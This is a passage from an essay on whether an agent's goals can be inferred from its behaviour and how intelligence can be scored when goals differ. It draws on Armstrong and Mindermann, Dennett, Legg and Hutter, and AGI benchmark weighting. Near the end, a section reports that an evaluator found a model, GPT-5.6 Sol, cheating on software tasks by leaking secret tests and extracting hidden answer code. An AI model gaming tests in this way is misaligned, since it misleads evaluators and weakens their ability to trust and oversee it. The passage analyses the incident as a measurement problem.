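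To test whether simplicity would pick out the sensible interpretation, they measure the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a goal that fit the man can easily work out his behaviour from them. So no interpretation can be much shorter than the shortest description of his behaviour.
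2. We can turn that description into any of the degenerate interpretations by adding very little, such as "and this is exactly what he wants".
3. So the degenerate interpretations are about as short as an interpretation can be.
4. The sensible interpretation also has to specify which of his actions were mistakes, and how bad they were. So it is probably longer.

Suppose a person's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, a degenerate interpretation of it takes 1,000,050, and the sensible interpretation takes 1,010,000. Under the usual rule that each extra bit halves an interpretation's probability, the sensible one has almost no probability.

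The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Their supporting example is anchoring, in which thinking about an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But if the man's brain does contain something like a goal and a forgetful planner, the shortest description of his behaviour might already include both. The sensible interpretation would then be about as short as the others, which still wouldn't single it out. And we can always reverse both the goal and the planner by adding just two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether he wants an accurate total or wants to avoid one.

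People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn by observing behaviour. They call this an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is slightly inexact, since what a man wants is a matter of fact. But calling Friday a mistake means saying that he ought to have written down the total, given what he wanted, and we can't learn that from his behaviour alone.

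A normative assumption in this sense doesn't have to be about which goals are worth having. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers where an agent is heading from the first part of its path. The model relies on the assumptions that the agent takes something close to the shortest route and that the agent's goal is on a fixed list. Someone can make both assumptions without thinking any of the destinations is worth reaching. But the list excludes strange goals in advance, such as taking exactly the route the agent took.

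### The saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked whether a person could want just anything. Her example is a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thought we would then try to find out what he saw in it. He might see it as a symbol, find it delightful, or want something to call his own. If he insisted that nothing about the mud was desirable and that he merely happened to want it, she thought he would be talking nonsense.

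Anscombe required only that the person see something good in what he wants, not that it be good. She thought that even Satan could make sense of "Evil be thou my good" by saying that evil leaves his will free and unsubmissive. The grass counter meets her requirement because he enjoys counting. A Humean could reply that a man might be baffling and still want what he says he wants. But the Humean has to explain what makes it true that the man *wants* the mud and isn't just in the habit of asking for it.

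The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that anyone who interprets another person has to rely on their own view of what is sensible. Suppose the grass counter goes home when it starts to rain. We assume that he dislikes getting wet and thinks he will get wet if he stays. But he would do the same if he loved getting wet and thought the park was the driest place in town. We could work out either his desires or his beliefs if we knew the other, but we start out knowing neither.

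Davidson's solution was to assume that other people mostly believe what is true and want what is good, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought we needed this assumption because if we couldn't interpret someone as largely consistent and largely right, we would have no grounds for saying that he had beliefs or desires at all.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought we should credit people with the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived their life, which may include false beliefs if others have deceived them. In a 1983 paper, he compared the desire for a long life with the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants to live for an even number of weeks. A man who knows he was born on a Tuesday would behave the same way with either desire. Lewis thought that charity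 favours crediting him with the ordinary one.

The principle of charity allows us to attribute some strange goals. The grass counter eats when he is hungry, looks before he crosses the road and solves mathematical problems to pay his rent. Because we understand so much of what he does, we can also make sense of one odd final goal. The principle therefore doesn't imply that his goal is unreasonable.

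### Facts about minds or the interpreter's values

If we have to interpret people by our own standards, their goals may seem to depend on our values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies that strengthen this worry. In one, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

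Lewis could reply that charity is part of what it is to have a desire, not just a habit of interpreters. He thought that some ways of classifying things are more natural than others, whoever does the classifying, and that this helps determine what people's desires are about. On this view, an interpreter who found even numbers of weeks sacred, and so attributed the strange desire to everybody, would be wrong.

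An interpreter can also assume that people are likely to want something without thinking they ought to want it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal is trying to do in most situations. A biologist can guess that a stag wants to fight without approving of fighting.

But we can't rule out every rival interpretation by appealing to biology. Natural selection favours behaviour that keeps animals alive. An animal that wanted to die, but was perfectly bad at getting what it wanted, would behave the same way and leave just as many descendants. To rule this out, we need a claim about what wanting is. Plausibly, wanting something involves being in a state that tends to make you bring it about. If so, an animal that reliably avoids death doesn't want to die, whatever the interpreter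 values. This excludes the perfectly bad planner, but we still can't tell from it whether the grass counter made a mistake on Friday.

We know much less about what language models are likely to want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers the suggestion that a model's goal is to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training lowers. This is like saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. It may help explain how the system developed, but we wouldn't necessarily expect the system to think about it. Interpreters are therefore often unsure of both the model's beliefs and its goals, and there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct.

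### The description that predicts best

For the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal is a good way to predict what it will do. He called this taking the "intentional stance", in contrast to the "physical stance" of predicting it from physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of his examples:

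- **A stone.** We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola. It is easier to use Newton's laws.
- **A thermostat.** "It turns the heating on when the temperature drops below the setting" and "it wants to keep the room at that temperature" are about equally simple.
- **A game-playing computer.** The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo consists of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

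The best description can also depend on what the observer is doing. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, gives the example of a house with a thermostat. The residents do best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, but a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism.

Dennett's method starts from the charitable assumption that the system has the beliefs and desires it *ought* to have, given its situation and purpose. But the resulting predictions can be wrong. If you decide that the grass counter is looking for mud, you will be wrong about where he goes tomorrow, whether or not you think mud is worth looking for. Several interpretations may still predict correctly, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are in general many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

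Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare a description that treats a system as a device, listing its response to each input, with one that treats it as an agent and gives its goal. Shorter descriptions get more weight. If the agent description takes 20 bits, the device description takes 30 and both fit the behaviour equally well, the agent description is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely. The stone's made-up utility function scores poorly because it is no shorter than a description of everything the stone does.

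They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, for example by following the walls. An agent headed for one of the balloons but occasionally made a wrong move. The calculation attributed some paths to a device and others to an agent. It could also allow for an agent that switched to a different balloon, as long as this was rare.

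This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that preferring short descriptions doesn't reveal people's goals, because Orseau and colleagues fix the planner in advance. They assume that an agent picks the best available action apart from random slips, so they use simplicity only to choose between goals, and their experiment has only four. Their method would have trouble with a grass counter who forgets to write down his total *every* Friday. Since his lapses aren't random, someone using the method might conclude that he wants to leave Fridays out.

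We can find an agent's goals by compressing its behaviour, given an assumption about how rational it is, without judging which goals are good. The result still depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, because observers differ in what they already know and in which descriptions they find easy to use. But it doesn't depend on the observer's values, so even someone who hates Go can use "it wants to win at Go" as a short description of an agent's behaviour.

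### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. To allow for clumsy agents, they use the level of skill that best predicts the mouse. The calculation uses natural logarithms:

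- The best prediction that supposes the mouse wants cheese gives an 80% chance of moving towards it. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
- A random guess gives each direction a 50% chance. Its score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
- The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, about 0.19.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A stone also scores 0, because nothing it does affects whether it gets the cheese. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that its goal is to get the cheese and that it always does the opposite of what would achieve this. This mouse is another example of the perfectly bad planner. MacDermott and colleagues note that a small change to the formula would make this mouse's score negative.

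If we don't know the goal, we can try many goals and keep the one with the highest score. Somebody has to decide which goals to try, because if we include a goal for every possible way of moving, a mouse that always turns left gets a perfect score for wanting to turn left.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that these problems can't be solved in general and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. For example, a mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece, any piece, any food, or the cheese now but not later. The paper concludes that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a certain model, not a property of the system.

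This seems too strong. We can give the mouse a different piece of cheese, or bread, and see what it does. Such tests can exclude many possible goals, though never all of them, and the mouse's response doesn't depend on our values. Rajcic and Søgaard do accept that the measures can be useful if people are open about the assumptions behind them.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something slightly different, which is how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that they give it:

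goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model is able to build an 18 cm tower, and would build a 14 cm one by choosing blocks at random. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores (17 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14), or 0.75. In tests of eight models in spring 2025, most didn't fully use their abilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once.

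A low score could mean that the model was making a half-hearted effort to build the tower. But developers often train models to keep their answers short, so the model could also have been trying hard both to build the tower and to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

### Looking inside the system

Separating goals from mistakes would be easier if we could look at the mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behaviour, and systems that behave in the same way can work differently inside. If we found the part of a program that stores its goal, we could change the goal and see whether the program behaves differently, which would show whether its planner uses the goal or ignores it.

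The part of a system that represents its goal isn't easy to find. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal in such different ways that the goal leaves no common trace. This is a problem for methods that examine a network's settings, but researchers can also study a network's activity while it runs.

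Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They told the model to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid, moving one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and some had many more walls than others. For each combination of size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

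In a separate test of 100 runs, Arghal and colleagues added a useless key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that didn't take the model efficiently towards the goal square, 75% took it towards the key. We could say that the model's only goal was to reach the square and that the key distracted it, or that getting the key was also one of its goals. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but its moves fit both descriptions.

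They then trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activity. The classifier correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's apparent failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

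This is some evidence about which of the model's moves were mistakes, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which goals are sensible. But the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction missed some of what the model was using. The model's choices also changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in every layer at once, so it isn't yet clear that the decoded activity was guiding its moves.

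The classifier also revealed something closer to the model's beliefs than to its goals. It showed roughly where the model took the goal square to be, but Arghal and colleagues had to assume that the model was trying to get there. This was reasonable because they had told the model to go there, but the runs with the useless key leave open whether it had other goals too.

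## Measuring intelligence when goals cannot be ranked

If we know an agent's goal, because we worked it out or set it ourselves, there is often a fact about how good the agent is at achieving it. If a square metre of lawn has 14,212 blades of grass, someone who counts 14,210 has done better than someone who counts 9,000. Even someone who thinks counting grass is a waste of a life can check the totals and agree.

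We have to say exactly what the goal is. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes two agents that can earn up to 1 point in each round of a game. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. Once we say how many rounds count, there is a fact about which agent did better.

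When people ask how intelligent someone is, they usually want to know how well that person can achieve more than one goal. To give a single score across several goals, we have to decide how much each of them counts.

### Three agents and two goals

Suppose three agents each pursue two goals, counting grass and solving mathematical problems, and get a score from 0 to 1 on each:

| Agent | Counting | Mathematics | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
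|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

B ranks first with equal weights, but A ranks first if counting has a weight of 0.8. The order switches when the weight on counting passes 5/9, or about 0.56. Leo, who counts grass, might choose weights that favour A, while Ruth, who values achievement, might choose weights that favour B. They could agree on the scores for every goal and still disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent.

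C does worse than the others at both goals, so C comes last under any positive weights. Ruth and Leo can agree about this without agreeing on which goal matters more.

The scale used for each goal also affects the ranking. Suppose an examiner thinks near-perfect work deserves much more credit than fair work, so she squares every score. With equal weights, A now comes first with an average of 0.425, B comes second with 0.37, and C is still last.

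Even if there were facts about which goals are worth pursuing, they might not settle how much each goal should count in a test of intelligence. Vaccinating children is worth far more than winning at chess, but a chess game may be a better test of how well someone plans. Unless intelligence includes the ability to judge goals, a realist like Parfit needs a further argument to derive a goal's weight in the test from its value.

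The choice of weights often makes little difference when comparing people. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, since people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. Few pairs of such people are like A and B. Machines can be much more uneven. IBM's Deep Blue played chess better than almost anyone, but Legg and Hutter point out that it would have been useless if the rules had changed, whereas Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

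### Measuring success by the agent's own ranking

We could try to avoid comparing goals by asking only how well each agent gets what it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, proposed a measure of this kind in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. To use it, we need the agent's ranking of the possible outcomes, and a measure of how likely each outcome would be if nobody were trying to bring anything about. We then calculate:

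optimisation power = log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ chance of an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

Ten coins can land in 1,024 ways. If a woman who wants as many heads as possible turns all ten heads up, only 1 arrangement in 1,024 is as good by her ranking, so she scores log<sub>2</sub>(1,024), or 10 bits. If she wanted as few heads as possible, every arrangement would be at least as good as hers. The chance of a random arrangement doing as well would be 1, so the same ten heads would score 0 bits.

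This suits a Humean, because we can calculate the score without deciding whether heads are worth wanting. But the score also depends on what we think would have happened anyway. If each coin had a 90% chance of landing heads, she would score only about 1.5 bits for ten heads. The score also depends on which outcomes would satisfy her. If she would have been just as happy with nine heads as with ten, 11 of the 1,024 arrangements would be good enough, and she would score about 6.5 bits for turning over the same fair coins.

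Comparisons between tasks are harder. Someone who opens a lock with about a million combinations scores 20 bits, but may have found the combination on a slip of paper. Readers of the post objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely things, and that the score seems to depend mostly on how many possibilities there are. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to achieve unlikely goals efficiently in many areas.

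To compare two minds in this way, we would have to decide how many bits in chess are worth one bit in medicine. Adding up all the bits gives the most influence to the areas with the most possible outcomes.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that didn't favour any culture or species. They collected definitions by experts and summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is:

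Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sup>π</sup><sub>μ</sub>

- **π** is the agent, or more exactly a rule for choosing its next action given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
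- **V<sup>π</sup><sub>μ</sub>** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
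- **Σ** means that we add up the weighted rewards over all the environments in E.
- **Υ(π)** is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Goals have no symbol of their own in the formula and enter through the rewards, which come from the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and gets a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. Giving the player a dollar for each *wrong* guess instead would change the goal, and would count as a different environment under the formula. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because we can't always explain a goal to a dog or a machine, but we can condition a dog with treats.

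The formula gives simpler environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so we can't give them all the same positive weight and get a finite total. And Legg and Hutter think it is intelligent to expect simple patterns. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the expression 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. An agent that expects 10 will do better in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

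These weights produce some surprising rankings. Legg and Hutter imagine a very basic program that keeps a table of what it has seen and done, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward so far. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. This ranking is sensible if we want to measure generality, but someone who cared mainly about chess would choose other weights.

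In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard questioned whether the weights should be based on simplicity. He argued that it makes sense to prefer short programs when they are answers, because simple explanations are more likely to be true, but that the programs in the formula are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, which arguably ought to count for more. Hibbard also noted that if there are infinitely many environments, the weights must still shrink towards zero for very complex ones.

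### When the grass counter takes the test

Suppose the grass counter takes Legg and Hutter's test. He understands the coin game at once, but he doesn't want dollars, so he guesses carelessly and spends the time thinking about lawns. He does the same in every other environment. He will get a poor score however intelligent he is, because the formula counts only the rewards he collects.

An agent could score even lower by trying to fail. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it exactly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that a version of AIXI that tried to get as little reward as possible would get the lowest possible score. They also note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. The reward-minimizing version would need all of AIXI's skill at predicting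 the results of its actions.

A tester could reward the grass counter with something he wants, such as free afternoons in the park. This works with many people and animals because they can use the reward for their own ends. But the tester has to know what those ends are, and an agent that wants nothing the tester can offer will still score badly.

Legg and Hutter granted that humans interpret situations as good or bad internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They thought a more accurate model would consist of an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that gives out the rewards. But they warned that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, it could give itself the maximum all the time, much as a person might take drugs.

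So the test needs goals that the agent can't rewrite to suit itself. Otherwise, the measure would be as uninformative as the utility function on which a stone always succeeds. But if the tester supplies the goals, a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't get the rewards or that it didn't want them.

### How the choice of machine changes the score

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are many such machines, and an environment that has a short program on one may need a long program on another.

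Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to an environment's shortest program, because a translation program allows one machine to imitate the other. But each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 100-bit translation program could shrink it by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>. They acknowledge that this could change the order of the agents, but expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

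Hibbard showed how to build a universal machine that favours any chosen environment. For example, the one-bit program "1" could produce an environment that rewards counting grass, while every other working program has to start with at least eleven zeros. The grass-counting environment then gets a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together get less than 1/1,000. The machine can still run every program, so it qualifies as universal, but an agent that counts grass would do very well on the test.

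Leike and Hutter proved more general results under a few conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and the importance of rewards at different times adds up to a finite total. They allow a somewhat larger class of environments than Legg and Hutter did. They also allow any universal machine. Under these conditions:

- **Any behaviour that a computer could carry out can look intelligent.** For any such behaviour, including doing nothing, there is a universal machine on which it scores as close as you like to the highest score possible on that machine.
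- **AIXI can look stupid.** If someone designs AIXI for one universal machine, there is another on which it scores as close as you like to 0, while other agents score as close as you like to 1.

To prove the result about AIXI, Leike and Hutter look at its first action. They then imagine an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

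The result about other behaviours relies on an environment that proceeds as usual as long as the agent follows a chosen rule. Once the agent departs from the rule, it never gets any reward again. With enough weight on this environment, almost nothing can beat following the rule, even if the rule is to do nothing.

These results don't imply that all agents are equally intelligent. Each agent has a definite score once we have chosen a machine, and most people would think a machine designed to reward doing nothing was a bad choice. But Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the advantages of their definition, saying that it doesn't depend on subjective criteria, which is true only after someone has chosen the machine.

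### Doing without weights

C came last whatever the weights, so we might hope to rank one agent above another only when it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Economists call an agent Pareto optimal if no other agent beats it in this way. In the table, A and B are Pareto optimal but C isn't.

Leike and Hutter proved that if we consider all computable environments, *every* way of behaving is Pareto optimal. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

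1. Suppose that a rival does at least as well as C in every environment, and better in at least one.
2. The rival must then behave differently from C at some point.
3. There is an environment that leads both of them to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for doing what C does and 0 forever for doing anything else.
4. C does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't do at least as well everywhere.

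This requires only that rewards after that point still have some weight. The environment in the third step is quite simple, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. C came last in the table only because the table had two goals. If we add a third goal of behaving exactly as C does, C will succeed perfectly and the others won't.

If we instead weight all goals equally and include the opposite of each goal, agents A, B and C all average exactly 0.5, provided they behave as before. A scores 0.9 at counting grass accurately, so it scores 0.1 at failing to. Its average over the four goals is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.8) ÷ 4, or 0.5.

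Hibbard proved that, under certain conditions, even an agent that changes its behaviour when it knows the goal has changed scores no better than any other. He considered a finite set of environments that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. For every such environment that gives a high reward for some action, another is identical except that it gives a low reward for that action. An agent therefore cannot learn from experience which actions will be rewarded next, and every agent gets the same score, which is 0.5 if the only rewards are 0 and 1.

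Critics had used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. They are right, but it follows that a measure can distinguish between agents only if it gives some environments more weight than others, and those weights need their own justification.

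### Choosing weights more carefully

We could look for a universal machine that is more natural than the rest. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. In 2010, the mathematician Markus Müller tried to define naturalness using a random walk between machines, in which a step is more likely if the first machine can imitate the second with a short program. The most natural machines would be the ones the walk visited most often if it settled into a stable pattern, but Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

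Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, and requiring short programs may be too weak a safeguard. On one of Leike and Hutter's biased machines, an agent does best by following a given rule as long as it expects at least 1/1,024 of the maximum future reward. That machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine needs a longer program to imitate the biased one, but not much longer if the rule is as simple as doing nothing.

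Even with a natural machine, we would still need a reason to think that what is simple for that machine should get more weight in measuring intelligence. Favoring simplicity is plausible for prediction, where simple patterns seem to have served people well, but it is less obviously right for goals. A short program could reward an agent for alternating between two buttons, while a program that rewards it for curing a disease could be very long.

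Other researchers have restricted the range of environments. In the C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, people continue sequences of letters such as "a, d, g, j". One answer to each question, in this case "m", is much simpler than the alternatives, so a change of machine is less likely to affect which answer is correct. But the test measures only pattern recognition, and Legg and Hutter objected that an intelligent agent also has to act.

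Hibbard proposed testing agents in environments written in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, with a minimum and maximum length for each program. No single environment could then dominate the score, and harder environments could count for more. He chose numerical programs because they resemble the physical world, where similar situations tend to have similar results. He acknowledged relying on intuitions that humans developed by using their minds in that world. Such a test could be fair among agents that will operate in our world, but it wouldn't have the independence from human concerns that Legg and Hutter wanted.

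Michael Timothy Bennett argued that Legg and Hutter treat a mind as separate from the world, with a machine to interpret between them, and that the score depends on that machine. His more ambitious proposal, in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), treats thinking as part of the world and measures "weakness", which indicates how many tasks an agent's model can be used to complete. If one model covers all the tasks that another covers and some others too, it is hard to deny that it is more general. But if two models each cover tasks the other doesn't, comparing them by counting tasks gives every task the same weight. We also have to decide whether counting the grass in a hundred parks is one task or a hundred. Bennett settles how to count tasks by starting with a finite set of simple programs that describe the agent's physical machinery, but it isn't obvious that scores would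 then be comparable between machines with different machinery.

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure called "pragmatic general intelligence." An agent's score is roughly its expected performance on goals drawn from one probability distribution, in environments drawn from another. Goertzel didn't claim that either distribution was the correct one, so anyone using the measure has to say which distributions they chose.

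On this approach, "B is more intelligent than A" is incomplete, but "B is more intelligent than A when counting and mathematics matter equally" is a fact that Leo and Ruth can both accept. Rawls's point about good watches also applies. Goertzel's measure still needs a way to give the grass counter his goals, so it doesn't solve the problem of an agent that ignores them.

### Weights in a test of artificial general intelligence

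Researchers who test real AI systems face the same choice. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The paper draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how human mental abilities correlate. Its test weights ten areas equally, including mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, and hearing.

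OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on this test, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the areas equal weight to reward breadth, but said that other weights could be reasonable. The first row of this table uses their weights, and the other rows apply two invented sets of weights to the same results:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each of the ten areas | 27% | 57% |
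| 20% each for general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning; the other six areas share 20% | 39% | 79% |
| 20% each for the three kinds of memory; the other seven areas share 40% | 24% | 44% |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every area, so its overall score is higher under any non-negative weights, unless all the weight falls on areas where they tied. The claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 is therefore much safer than the claim that it is 57% of the way to AGI.

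Leaving an ability out gives it a weight of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to a single score for sensory and motor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive scores that couldn't sense or move would get only 50%. Human psychology therefore doesn't seem to settle the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes the psychological theory, which was developed independently of disputes about AI, from the later choice of weights. It also points out that fixing the list of areas in advance prevents a system from passing by excelling only at the ones that suit it.

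Some critics object to adding up the scores at all. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing long-term memories. The system earns 9 points for its speed, and Reynolds objects that speed cannot make up for being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They grant that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for each area alongside the total.

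We could instead use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that a low score in one area pulls down the whole result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses this method with data from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, which would make its overall result 0, so the method replaces zeros with one millionth. If we apply this to GPT-5's ten main scores, the result is about 15%. Replacing zeros with one thousandth would double it to about 31%.

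### Deciding whether cheating counts as success

The uncertainty can also arise within a single task, when it's unclear what should count as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on software tasks to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled humans.

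In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

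- **As failures,** which is METR's usual method, they gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- **Leaving them out** gave about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- **As successes,** they gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

The estimate of 71 hours is so uncertain partly because there were few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection that January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts then left no data for several of the most informative tasks.

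The choice also affected how the model compared with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. The highest estimate would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it didn't conclude that the model's abilities were a matter of opinion. It used other test results and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. METR also noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might remove some of the difficulty in measuring its abilities.

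A model that extracts the answer to a programming test has failed if the goal is to write a program that works, but has succeeded, perhaps impressively, if the goal is to pass the test by any means. A company that wants to buy working software has good reason to use the lower estimate of the model's ability. Someone who wants to know whether a model could get around its developers' safeguards has reason to count the exploit as evidence of skill.

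## Whether intelligence includes the ability to judge goals

Wanting to count grass does not lower the grass counter's score on Legg and Hutter's formula or similar measures. His score drops only if he counts badly or ignores the goals a tester sets him. But some people who call his goal stupid mean it literally. They think an intelligent person would notice that counting grass is a poor use of a life, and that failing to notice this is a failure of intelligence, like missing the pattern in a series of numbers. If they are right, these measures leave out part of intelligence.

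### The agent that counts sand

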